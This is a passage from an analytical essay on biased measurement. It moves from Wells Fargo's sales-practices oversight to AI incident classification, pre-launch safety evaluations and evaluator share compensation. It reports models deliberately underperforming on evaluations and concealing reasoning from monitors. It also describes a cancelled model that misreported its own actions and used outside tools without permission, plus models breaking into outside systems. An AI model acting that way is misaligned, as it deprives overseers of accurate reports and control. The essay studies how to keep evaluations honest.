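| 2013, until December | Anyone above a set count, such as 50 suspicious accounts in five months | 38 (in November) |
| December 2013 to July 2014 | Nobody, because the bank had paused the search | 0 |
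| July 2014 to March 2015 | The top 0.01% of employees (a "99.99%" threshold) | About 4 |
| April 2015 to September 2016 | The top 0.05% (a "99.95%" threshold) | About 18 |

The switch from a set count to a percentage meant that the search would flag about the same number of employees however common misconduct was. The top 0.01% of 40,000 employees is four people, and if every employee had doubled the number of fake accounts they opened, the search would still have flagged about four. Such a rule can help a small team decide whom to investigate first, but the number of people it flags doesn't measure the size of the problem.

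Changing the percentage threshold also makes later figures hard to interpret. In a July 2016 presentation, the bank reported that cases from this search had risen 121% in a year, and the OCC cites the rise as evidence that misconduct was still growing. But if the presentation compared the first six months of each year, the new threshold alone would have raised the count from about 66 to 108, an increase of 64%. The rest of the increase may reflect more misconduct or some other change in how the team worked.

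The consulting firm PwC later reviewed the bank's accounts for January 2013 to September 2016 and found about a million that showed signs of simulated funding. The OCC estimates that the team's own search had identified some 700 employees, who were responsible for about 24,500 such accounts. That would be 2.4% of PwC's total.

Both numbers are rough. PwC counted every account it could not rule out as unauthorized, so its total of a million includes some that customers had wanted. The OCC reached 24,500 by assuming 35 accounts for each employee, a figure taken from the bank's data on a single month, and the worst offenders may have kept going for longer. But even if each employee had opened three times as many, and only half of PwC's accounts were unauthorized, the search would have found only about 15% of the unauthorized accounts. The OCC's conclusion that the search missed most of the problem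 would still be correct.

### A risk officer with two managers

Claudia Russ Anderson was the Community Bank's group risk officer from 2004 to 2016, and took charge of the oversight team in 2012. She reported directly to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank and was ultimately responsible for its sales goals. From the autumn of 2013 she also had a secondary reporting line to Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer of the whole bank. The directors say Loughlin depended on Russ Anderson for information about the Community Bank, and was largely limited to trying to persuade Tolstedt to pay more attention to the problem.

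Loughlin met Russ Anderson alone every month, but testified that he first heard of the thresholds at a committee meeting in April 2015. He found the idea "troubling". According to the OCC's decision, Russ Anderson also softened the wording of documents. When colleagues asked her to add the current weaknesses in sales practices to a presentation for senior managers, she replied that she would rather explain them aloud, because regulators would see the slides. The OCC found that she then did not explain them. In an audit memo, she changed "repeat sales offenders" to "second time training notifications". The decision also found that she misled the OCC's examiners in 2015, partly by telling them of 190 dismissals when she knew that the bank dismissed at least a thousand people a year.

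Russ Anderson denies misleading anyone. She argued that the examiners already knew the dismissal figures, that she had discussed thresholds with the OCC in 2013, and that nobody asked about them in 2015. She had no power to change the sales goals, but she had persuaded Tolstedt to drop a January sales campaign that encouraged misconduct. The number of risk staff in her department grew from 261 to 480 in 2015. In her view, misconduct was confined to "hotspots". She told American Banker, for its article *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, that the bank's 5,300 dismissals over five years came to less than one per branch per year, and that other banks were no better.

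The dismissals are weak evidence for her, since a team that refers few cases will cause few dismissals. Her claim that misconduct fell under her controls has more support than the OCC acknowledged. The OCC held that the evidence did not show an overall decline, citing rising complaints in 2015 and a rise in the team's cases in 2016. Yet the PwC figures it relied on elsewhere imply about 700,000 suspect accounts a year in 2013 and 2014, about 331,000 in 2015, and 171,000 in the first nine months of 2016. The directors' consultants also found that allegations peaked in late 2013 and then fell. The cause of the decline is unclear, because the bank had slowed the growth of its sales goals over the same period and the *Los Angeles Times* had begun to write about the problem. Even after the decline, there were far more suspect accounts than her team was finding.

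Why she would have played the problem down is also uncertain. The OCC's lawyers argued that she gained from it through her pay and by keeping her job, but the Comptroller rejected both arguments for lack of evidence. The directors thought she and Tolstedt probably withheld information because they wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms, and did not mean to encourage misconduct. A rule covering only financial conflicts of interest would not have caught that motive. Her direct manager had built the sales system that her team was supposed to police, and that alone could have influenced her. Agents in the E-Settle experiments similarly favoured their clients even when they were paid a flat fee.

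### Penalties that mostly disappeared

In January 2025 the OCC fined Russ Anderson $10 million and banned her from banking. It also fined two former auditors. The OCC (2025) said that one of them, Paul McLinko, had failed to stay independent of the Community Bank. All three appealed, and the OCC settled with each of them within ten months.

| Former executive | Penalty in January 2025 | Penalty after the 2025 settlement |
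|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson, group risk officer | $10 million and a ban from banking | No fine and no ban |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, executive audit director | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The auditors settled in April, without admitting the allegations, to avoid further legal costs, according to Inman's *$18.5M In Fines Imposed On Former Wells Fargo Execs* (2025). Russ Anderson's settlement followed in October and "replaced and superseded" the January orders, as Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025) explains. She remains under a personal cease-and-desist order. If she works for a bank again, she must show the settlement to its president or chief executive.

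The settlements do not show that the OCC was wrong, nor do they settle how many customers the team called. The Eighth Circuit's *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2025) shows that the two sides ended her appeal after filing written arguments but before a hearing, so the court never ruled on the findings. Her lawyers say the OCC finally understood that it had no case. The OCC maintains that its actions were "warranted and fully supported". The judge who first heard the case, now retired, guessed that the OCC expected little sympathy from the appeal courts, which have been cutting back regulators' powers to try cases themselves. The OCC had also come under new leadership.

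The findings about Russ Anderson's honesty depend on how one judge and one regulator read her testimony and emails, and no independent court has reviewed those findings. Anyone who cites the case should treat them as disputed.

The settlements show that a regulator's fines are an unreliable deterrent for people in Russ Anderson's position. The OCC brought charges in 2020, more than three years after the scandal broke, and took another five years to reach a decision, which it then gave up. But it collected more than $43 million from eight other executives, including $17.5 million from Stumpf and $17 million from Tolstedt. The bank's own measures had more effect on Russ Anderson. It dismissed her for cause in February 2017, and the OCC says she also had to give up millions of dollars in pay.

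### How many reviewers must agree that an AI incident is severe

An AI company faces the polling problem whenever it asks several people to confirm that an incident was severe. Suppose 100 severe events occur in a year and three reviewers assess each one independently, each recognizing a severe event 70% of the time. If the company reports an event only when all three call it severe, it will report 0.7³ of them, or about 34. With equally skilled and honest reviewers, it will report about 78 if two of the three are enough, and about 97 if any one is enough.

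Reviewers also mistake minor events for severe ones. Suppose the same company has 1,000 minor events in the year and each reviewer wrongly calls 10% of them severe. The table adds these false alarms and shows what would happen if an approaching launch made every reviewer eight percentage points less likely to recognize a severe event. Moore and colleagues found a bias of that size among auditors, but nobody knows whether it would be the same among incident reviewers.

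| Rule for calling an event severe | Severe events reported, out of 100 | The same, with an eight-point bias | Minor events reported by mistake, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers agree | 34 | 24 | 1 |
| Two of three agree | 78 | 68 | 28 |
| Any one is enough | 97 | 95 | 271 |

A manager who wanted fewer incidents classified as severe could achieve this without pressuring any reviewer, by requiring all three reviewers to agree instead of two. That change would cut the number by more than half and could easily pass for an improvement in rigour. Letting any one reviewer classify an incident as severe is the rule most resistant to bias, but it would overwhelm the company with false alarms. The obvious compromise is to let any one reviewer start a full investigation, then let two of the three decide the final classification once they have the results.

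These figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic for three colleagues who share a manager and a release date. Suppose the whole team has learned to regard 20 of the 100 severe events as normal, so all three reviewers miss them. Even if one reviewer's flag is enough for an event to be reported, the company will report at most 80. A fourth reviewer from the same team would miss those 20 too, but someone from outside might catch them.

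### What to settle before the first incident

The rules should first define severity, basing it on what the model did rather than on whether anyone was harmed. Until well into 2015, Wells Fargo's control staff believed that the unauthorized accounts caused no "customer harm", because they took the phrase to mean fees and penalties and did not count the misuse of customers' personal details. A definition based on damage would similarly treat an AI model's escape from its test environment as minor if the model broke nothing. An event could instead count as severe if, for example, a model used access that nobody had given it, hid its actions from the people monitoring it, or disabled a safeguard, even if no loss followed.

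The definition also needs to cover repetition. The Wells Fargo directors criticized the bank's lawyers, personnel staff and auditors for treating each complaint as a separate transaction, so that nobody put them together. An AI company could decide that five similar minor events within a month count as one severe event. The number is arbitrary, but it is better for staff to choose one in advance than to debate, a week before a launch, whether there is a pattern.

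Anyone on the staff should be able to raise an event's severity rating, but lowering it should be harder. A sensible rule would require two signatures for a downgrade, at least one from someone with no stake in the product's launch. Until both have signed, the event would keep its higher rating, so that delay does not favour the lower one. This probably encourages overclassification, so the company should count how many severe ratings it later lowers, to check whether its definition of "severe" is too broad.

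Whoever downgrades an event should write down which part of the definition it fails to meet. The reason should be one that someone else can check, such as "the model had permission to read this file", rather than "not significant". Staff may resist because regulators might read what they write, which is the reason Russ Anderson gave about her slides. Lawyers may also advise them to talk instead of writing. The company therefore has to require a written reason for every downgrade, so that an event without one stays classified as severe.

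Finally, a dated log should record every change to a definition, a threshold or the number of votes, with the names of the people who proposed and approved it. The most useful entry would compare how many of the last three months' events would count as severe under the old rule and under the new one. At Wells Fargo, an entry for July 2014 might have shown that the old rule had flagged 38 employees the previous November and that the new one would flag about four. Loughlin could then have questioned the change nine months earlier than he did. A new rule should apply only to later events, because otherwise a company could reclassify an awkward incident by changing the rule while the case is open.

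### Legal deadlines for reporting

Classification now has legal consequences for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

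SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's internal parameters, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and catastrophic harm of the kind the law exists to prevent. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This is the only category that can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it leaves the most discretion. An employee has to decide whether the model was deceptive, whether it acted outside such a test, and whether the increase in risk was material. Answering no to any of these means deciding that this category does not require a report.

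The company's own definition of "severe" should therefore be broader than the legal one. Staff can then investigate an event as severe while lawyers decide separately whether the company must report it to the state. If the two definitions were the same, the company would have to report every event rated severe, and staff would have a strong reason to avoid that rating.

The deadlines also limit how long a classification can take. The six business days in OpenAI's disclosure procedure would fit within California's 15 days, but the twelve business days for a minor investigation are about 16 calendar days and could miss the deadline. Neither would meet New York's 72 hours, so an incident that might fall under the RAISE Act needs a faster process. The clock may start before reviewers reach a verdict, so it is safer to record when any employee first reported the event and count from then. If three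 reviewers have 24 hours to rate the event separately, the lawyers have two days left under New York's deadline to decide and file a report.

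## Running evaluations against a release date

Evaluators usually know weeks ahead when their results are due. Even those who would never alter a score make many small choices before there is one, and they have less time for each choice as the launch approaches.

The date that matters can come before the public launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* cites Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, who argues that a misaligned model can cause harm during training or internal testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its model GPT-6 Astra, the company now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The evaluators' own colleagues are waiting for that result because they want the new model for their work.

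### Before there is a score

An evaluation team first chooses its tests. Models now score so highly on many older tests that evaluators learn little from the results about what else the models can do, and harder tests are slow and expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A team with two weeks left will be tempted to use the tests it already has.

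Time matters even more for elicitation. Suppose a test has 50 exercises, and the model solves each one in 10% of its attempts. It will solve about 5 exercises with one attempt at each, about 14 with three, and about 33 with ten. A team that runs out of time after three attempts has not falsified anything, but its score is less than half of what ten attempts would have given. Lack of time and a wish to launch both push the score down, so an outsider who finds weak elicitation can't tell which caused it.

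The team must also decide which runs to discard. If a server crashes or a tool the model needs is missing, the run doesn't measure the model's ability. But small faults are common, and an evaluator who dislikes a result will search harder for one. Low scores need the same scrutiny, because the model may have held back. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected.

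### Running the test again

Scores vary from one run to the next, partly because there is some randomness in a model's words and actions. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it scores 20 or more, and one model's true score, meaning its average over a very large number of runs, is 22. Single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of them fall between 19 and 25.

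The limit is (22 − 20) / 3 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations below the true score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a team that runs the test once will get a result below the limit, and so clear this dangerous model, about 25% of the time.

Now suppose the team runs the test four times and reports the lowest score. The model gets through unless all four runs reach 20, so the chance of clearing it is

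1 − 0.7475⁴ ≈ 0.69,

where 0.7475 is the chance that one run reaches the limit.

This can happen even if nobody intends to report the lowest score. Suppose the first run gives 23, which surprises the team, and someone notices that a tool responded slowly. The second gives 21, and someone else suggests a cleaner setup. The third gives 19, which looks right to the team, so they stop. A team that works like this and allows itself up to four runs also has a 69% chance of clearing the model, and needs fewer than three runs on average. Similarly, the European loan officers who re-entered their applicants' debts stopped when they got a convenient result.

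Discarding runs has a similar but smaller effect. Suppose two runs in five contain a small fault that doesn't change the score but would justify a rerun. If the team looks for faults only when the score reaches 20, the chance of clearing the model rises from 25% to 36%.

Other rules for combining four runs give very different results. The table also includes a model with a true score of 18, which the company should clear.

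| Score the team reports | Chance of clearing a model with a true score of 22 | Chance of clearing a model with a true score of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 25% | 75% |
| Lowest of four | 69% | Over 99% |
| Average of four | 9% | 91% |
| Highest of four | Under 1% | 31% |

Reporting the highest score is easier to defend than reporting the lowest, since a model that has solved 20 exercises once can presumably do it again. But it would also stop more than two thirds of the models with a true score of 18. Reporting the average leads to fewer mistakes overall. All these figures depend on the runs being independent, and four runs that share a broken tool give little more information than one.

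### Interpreting the threshold and writing the summary

With a numerical limit, the team at least knows what to compare the score with, but many thresholds are vaguer. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions that must be met before Anthropic's policy treats AI as dramatically accelerating progress. The company must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause. Staff therefore have to decide how to measure "overall" capabilities, which earlier period to use, and how much of the change to attribute to AI.

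Choices about how to analyse the data can decide the result. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models on one index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. An analyst who hoped for a figure above or below 2 could probably find a respectable method that produced one.

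Finally, someone has to summarize the results for executives or the public and choose what to put first. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Two points later, OpenAI said Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Since OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or better concealment. OpenAI favours the first explanation, because the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade. A summary could lead with either finding without containing a false sentence, though OpenAI did give the unwelcome one its own heading.

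Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer document behind the overview. According to its change log, the company expanded its account of the limitations and explained which alignment tests it had built only after training the model. The company also noted that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. This may be an ordinary correction after a busy launch, and the dated log is good practice, but anyone who decided on release day whether to rely on Astra did so without the fuller explanation.

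### A plan written before the first run

The simplest protection is to make these choices before anyone has seen a score. Evaluators write a plan, date it, and store it where they can't change it without others noticing.

| Step | What to write down beforehand |
|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Which tests the team will run, and on which version of the model |
| Elicitation | The tools, the attempts per exercise and the minimum number of working days |
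| Failed runs | The faults that void a run, and a person who will look for them without seeing the score |
| Repeat runs | How many runs the team will do, and that their average decides |
| Threshold | The data, the comparison period and the formula |
| Summary | A draft sentence for each possible result, including "we did not finish" |

In the worked example, a plan that commits the team to averaging four runs reduces the chance of clearing the dangerous model from 69% to 9%. The team can still repeat a suspicious run, but it has to report the extra run as a departure from the plan and explain why.

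Drafting a sentence in advance to report an unfinished evaluation matters because launch dates can change. If an executive moves the launch up by a week, a team without one may report the score it has, which is too low because the elicitation was too short. A team following the plan would report that it had no valid result, and whoever moved the date would have to decide whether to launch without one.

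A company can also require stronger evidence before it clears a model. In the example, it could require 95% confidence that the true score is below 20. The average of four runs would then have to be below about 17.5. The model with a true score of 22 would almost never pass, but the model with a true score of 18 would pass only 38% of the time. With sixteen runs, the average could be as high as 18.8, and the safer model would pass about 85% of the time. This rule gives an impatient product team a reason to want more testing, because that becomes the quickest way to get a safe model released.

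No plan can make people try hard at elicitation. Suppose an evaluator follows the plan but puts little thought into the model's instructions, which lowers its true score from 22 to 18. A team that averages four runs would then clear the model 91% of the time. More runs would make this worse, because they reduce random variation but not the error caused by the poor instructions. With sixteen runs, the team would clear the dangerous model more than 99% of the time, and the result would look very precise.

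Writing an evaluation plan before testing begins does not remove the stake that the people who write it have in the results. They can still choose easy tests, although they will find it harder to aim for a particular result before they know the scores. Someone outside the product's reporting line should therefore approve the plan.

A plan can also be too rigid. If an evaluator sees the model do something alarming that no planned test covers, it should still count. One way to handle this is to let unplanned findings make a verdict more cautious, but never less. This gives an evaluator who wants to stop a launch more freedom than one who wants it to go ahead. That seems acceptable for a threshold meant to prevent catastrophes, though a company should check how often such findings turn out to matter.

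### Accounts of shortened testing

Much of the public evidence that AI companies rush their evaluations comes from anonymous sources. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

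Similar complaints continued in 2026. Some testers told Axios they had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Outside researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit.

Readers can't check what these anonymous people saw or whether they had a grievance. But their accounts agree with one another over more than two years, and in its replies in 2024 and 2025 OpenAI mostly defended the quality of the tests rather than disputing how long they took. Less time does not always mean a worse test, since a team that has automated its grading may do in three days what once took a month. To judge whether the faster testing was as thorough, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the models got and how many planned tests the team dropped, and neither newspaper could supply a full record of that.

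Even if the accounts are accurate, they are weak evidence that personal stakes changed anyone's measurements. The people who complained seem to have wanted more time, which suggests that they had not adopted the launch date as their own goal. Executives had set the date, probably with competitors in mind, and putting evaluators on a flat salary would not have given them more time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher speaking under his own name, describes this competitive pressure in the podcast *The State of AI Safety with Steven Adler* (Frazier and Adler, 2025). He says that no AI company would choose its present safety practices if it had no rivals close behind.

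Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give outside evaluators access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. Chan was talking about outside organizations, but an employee who expects to be left out of the next project after a harsh report has the same reason. Chan did not give an example of an evaluator who softened a result.

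### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

Several of OpenAI's public decisions in 2026 delayed its own work. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company chose the cautious reading of an uncertain evaluation result. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with stronger safeguards and classified it as having reached the critical level.

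The clearest case came later that month. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on September 28, reported that the company had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. Reuters carried the news the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

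This is strong evidence that internal tests can stop a launch. It doesn't depend on anonymous sources, since a named executive explained the decision and OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The timing was awkward. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day. If safety evaluations at AI companies were a formality, it would be hard to explain why OpenAI abandoned a more capable model a few weeks before launch.

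The case is less informative about borderline results. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than a model OpenAI had already released, so the evaluators had an obvious comparison and a difference that was easy to defend. A bias like the one Moore and colleagues found among auditors would probably not have hidden such a decline. It could still matter for a model that scores 22 against a limit of 20. The public does not learn how many models passed narrowly.

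OpenAI also had strategic reasons to be careful. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cancelling probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have a year earlier, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale less than four weeks before and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI's strategy happened to favor the same decision as honest measurement, so a bad result for a model the company badly needed would be a harder test.

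No public information shows how the cancellation affected the researchers who raised the concerns. If managers treat it as a success in the researchers' next performance reviews, colleagues will find it easier to report the next bad result. The cancellation could make future evaluations worse if managers record it as a missed launch.

In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing down releases. This is OpenAI's own account, but the cancelled launch and the training pause make it believable. The slowdown also means that evaluators' results matter more to everyone around them, because many people have a reason to influence a test that can delay a product by a month. A company that strengthens its release rules should therefore expect more pressure on its measurement staff and protect them from it.

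Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down. The contrast does not show that either company had more honest evaluators, because the two were building different models under different rules, and executives who receive equally careful measurements can still disagree about how much risk to accept.

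### Just below a factor of two

The best-documented dispute about wording concerns Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That number matters because the company's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the speed of progress.

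METR also read the private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one. In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

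In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold, and that the August report understated the acceleration.

Honest disagreement explains much of this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's later figure of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. An Anthropic employee could sincerely believe that the real number was below 2 and write that it was.

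The public sentence was still worse than the private one, because it stated that the company was below the threshold when the estimate could fall on either side. Someone at Anthropic had recorded this doubt in the private report, but the public version left it out, which suggests that the problem lay in the summary and not in the measurement. Anthropic could have avoided this by publishing the central estimate with its range, though it may have considered the figures too sensitive.

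It is unclear who chose the public wording, or what they stood to gain from it. The company was preparing to list its shares, so it had an interest in a reassuring sentence. An employee who owned shares would have had the same interest, but so far there is no evidence that this influenced the text. Concern about secrecy could also explain the wording. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

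Anthropic's position changed quickly in November. In the week METR published its review, the company said in its filing for a share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Since the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August sentence had been misleading.

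METR's criticism is credible because its staff had unusual access. Over eleven weeks, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about fifteen interviews and examine internal data. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no other payment. However, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers can therefore see that the public sentence left out an important doubt, but they cannot tell from the published evidence whether the true figure in August was above or below 2.

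## Setting the pay of measurement staff

AI companies pay measurement staff partly in shares, as they do most of their employees. OpenAI advertised a job modelling threats for its Preparedness team at $325,000 a year plus equity. It offered $380,000 to $500,000 for a job researching cybersecurity risks, plus "generous equity" and, for eligible employees, a performance-related bonus. The size of the share grant and what the company counts as performance affect an evaluator's independence more than the salary does.

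### How shares tie an evaluator to a release

Shares usually vest, which means that an employee earns them in instalments, often over four years, and loses the rest on leaving. An evaluator halfway through such a grant can lose money if the share price falls, or can lose the unvested half if a quarrel with a manager leads to dismissal.

Many employees hold options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose the share price is $83 and a delayed release cuts it by 5%, or $4.15. For an employee who can buy at $2.91, the gain on each option falls from $80.09 to $75.94, also about 5%. For a recent recruit who can buy at $60, it falls from $23 to $18.85, or 18%. New evaluators may therefore have small holdings that lose an unusually large share of their value when a release is delayed.

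Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling shares at $83. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), the roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion between them. That is an average of nearly $44 million, but early employees hold far more than recent ones. Cameron also cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, though it comes from a model, not payroll records.

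Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In February 2026, Anthropic was planning one at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that staff then offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. The shares they kept gained value, because the company's valuation more than tripled by November. A chance to sell is therefore not enough to reduce an evaluator's stake, since the people most confident in the company will keep their shares.

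A stock-market listing makes it easier for staff to sell their shares, but they may have to wait to sell most of them. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), insiders can sell batches of their shares from December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, and a much larger batch just after the company publishes its annual results.

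These dates matter because even a brief fall in the price is expensive for someone about to sell. An evaluator who tests a model in January may know which week a bad result would cost them the most. US law also generally forbids employees to trade on important unpublished information, so an evaluator who finds something alarming can't sell before the news comes out.

An evaluator who holds shares in the company has a conflict of interest only to the extent that their report can affect the share price, and most price movements have nothing to do with evaluations. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.30 on their second, a fall of 9%. An evaluator with $2 million in shares would have lost about $180,000 in a day, but would have had no reason to alter a test result, because no result could have prevented the loss.

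Employees who plan to give their money away also have a stake in the company's share price. Anthropic matches employees' donations at up to three to one, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the value of the company's giving depends on its share price. If an employee pledges $1 million in shares and the company matches it with $3 million in shares, a 5% fall in the share price costs the charity $200,000. An evaluator who wants none of the money for themselves may still care a great deal about that loss.

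Anthropic seems aware of the problem. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, and that its chief executive has reportedly worried about AI workers putting money before the mission. The question may put off a few people, but most candidates can guess the answer the company wants.

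### OpenAI's exit agreements

Shares also give a company power over what its former employees say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Employees have already earned their vested shares, so this threat went well beyond the normal loss of unvested ones.

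Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the statement. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other executives had signed some documents containing such provisions, which made it harder to believe that they had not known about them.

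OpenAI reversed the policy within about a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told former employees it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Quartz adds that OpenAI promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it unless the promise not to criticise was mutual, an exception that may have left some people bound.

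The clause may have had an effect even if OpenAI never enforced it. An evaluator who expected to leave in a year or two had a reason to avoid a dispute, and former staff who knew how the company had run its tests had a reason to keep quiet about them. There is no evidence that anyone changed a measurement because of the clause. The open letter that three dismissed safety researchers published in October 2026 suggests that people now feel freer to criticise OpenAI after leaving.

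A private company that promises not to cancel vested shares still has some power over the employees who hold them, because it decides who may take part in its share sales. A better contract would guarantee that nothing an employee says in good faith about safety can affect their vested shares, the price the company pays to buy them back, or their right to sell them.

### What an adverse report costs its author

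Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million in shares and is about to report that a model has crossed a danger threshold. A delay would cut the value of the shares by 5%, and the report has a 20% chance of causing one. The evaluator's expected loss is

$2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = $20,000.

Suppose the report also lowers the evaluator's chance of promotion by 10 percentage points, and the promotion would be worth $750,000 in later pay. That costs

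$750,000 × 0.10 = $75,000.

In this example, replacing all the shares with cash would reduce the evaluator's expected loss from giving the company bad news by only about a fifth, to $75,000. But changing a single assumption can reverse the ranking.

| Changed assumption | Expected loss on shares | Expected loss on promotion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $75,000 |
| The evaluator holds $10 million in shares | $100,000 | $75,000 |
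| A delay cuts the value of the shares by 20% | $80,000 | $75,000 |
| The report is certain to cause a delay | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| The report lowers the chance of promotion by only 2 points | $20,000 | $15,000 |

Shares become the larger concern once the evaluator holds more than $7.5 million of them, if everything else stays the same. If the estimate Cameron cites is right, up to half of Anthropic's employees hold more than that.

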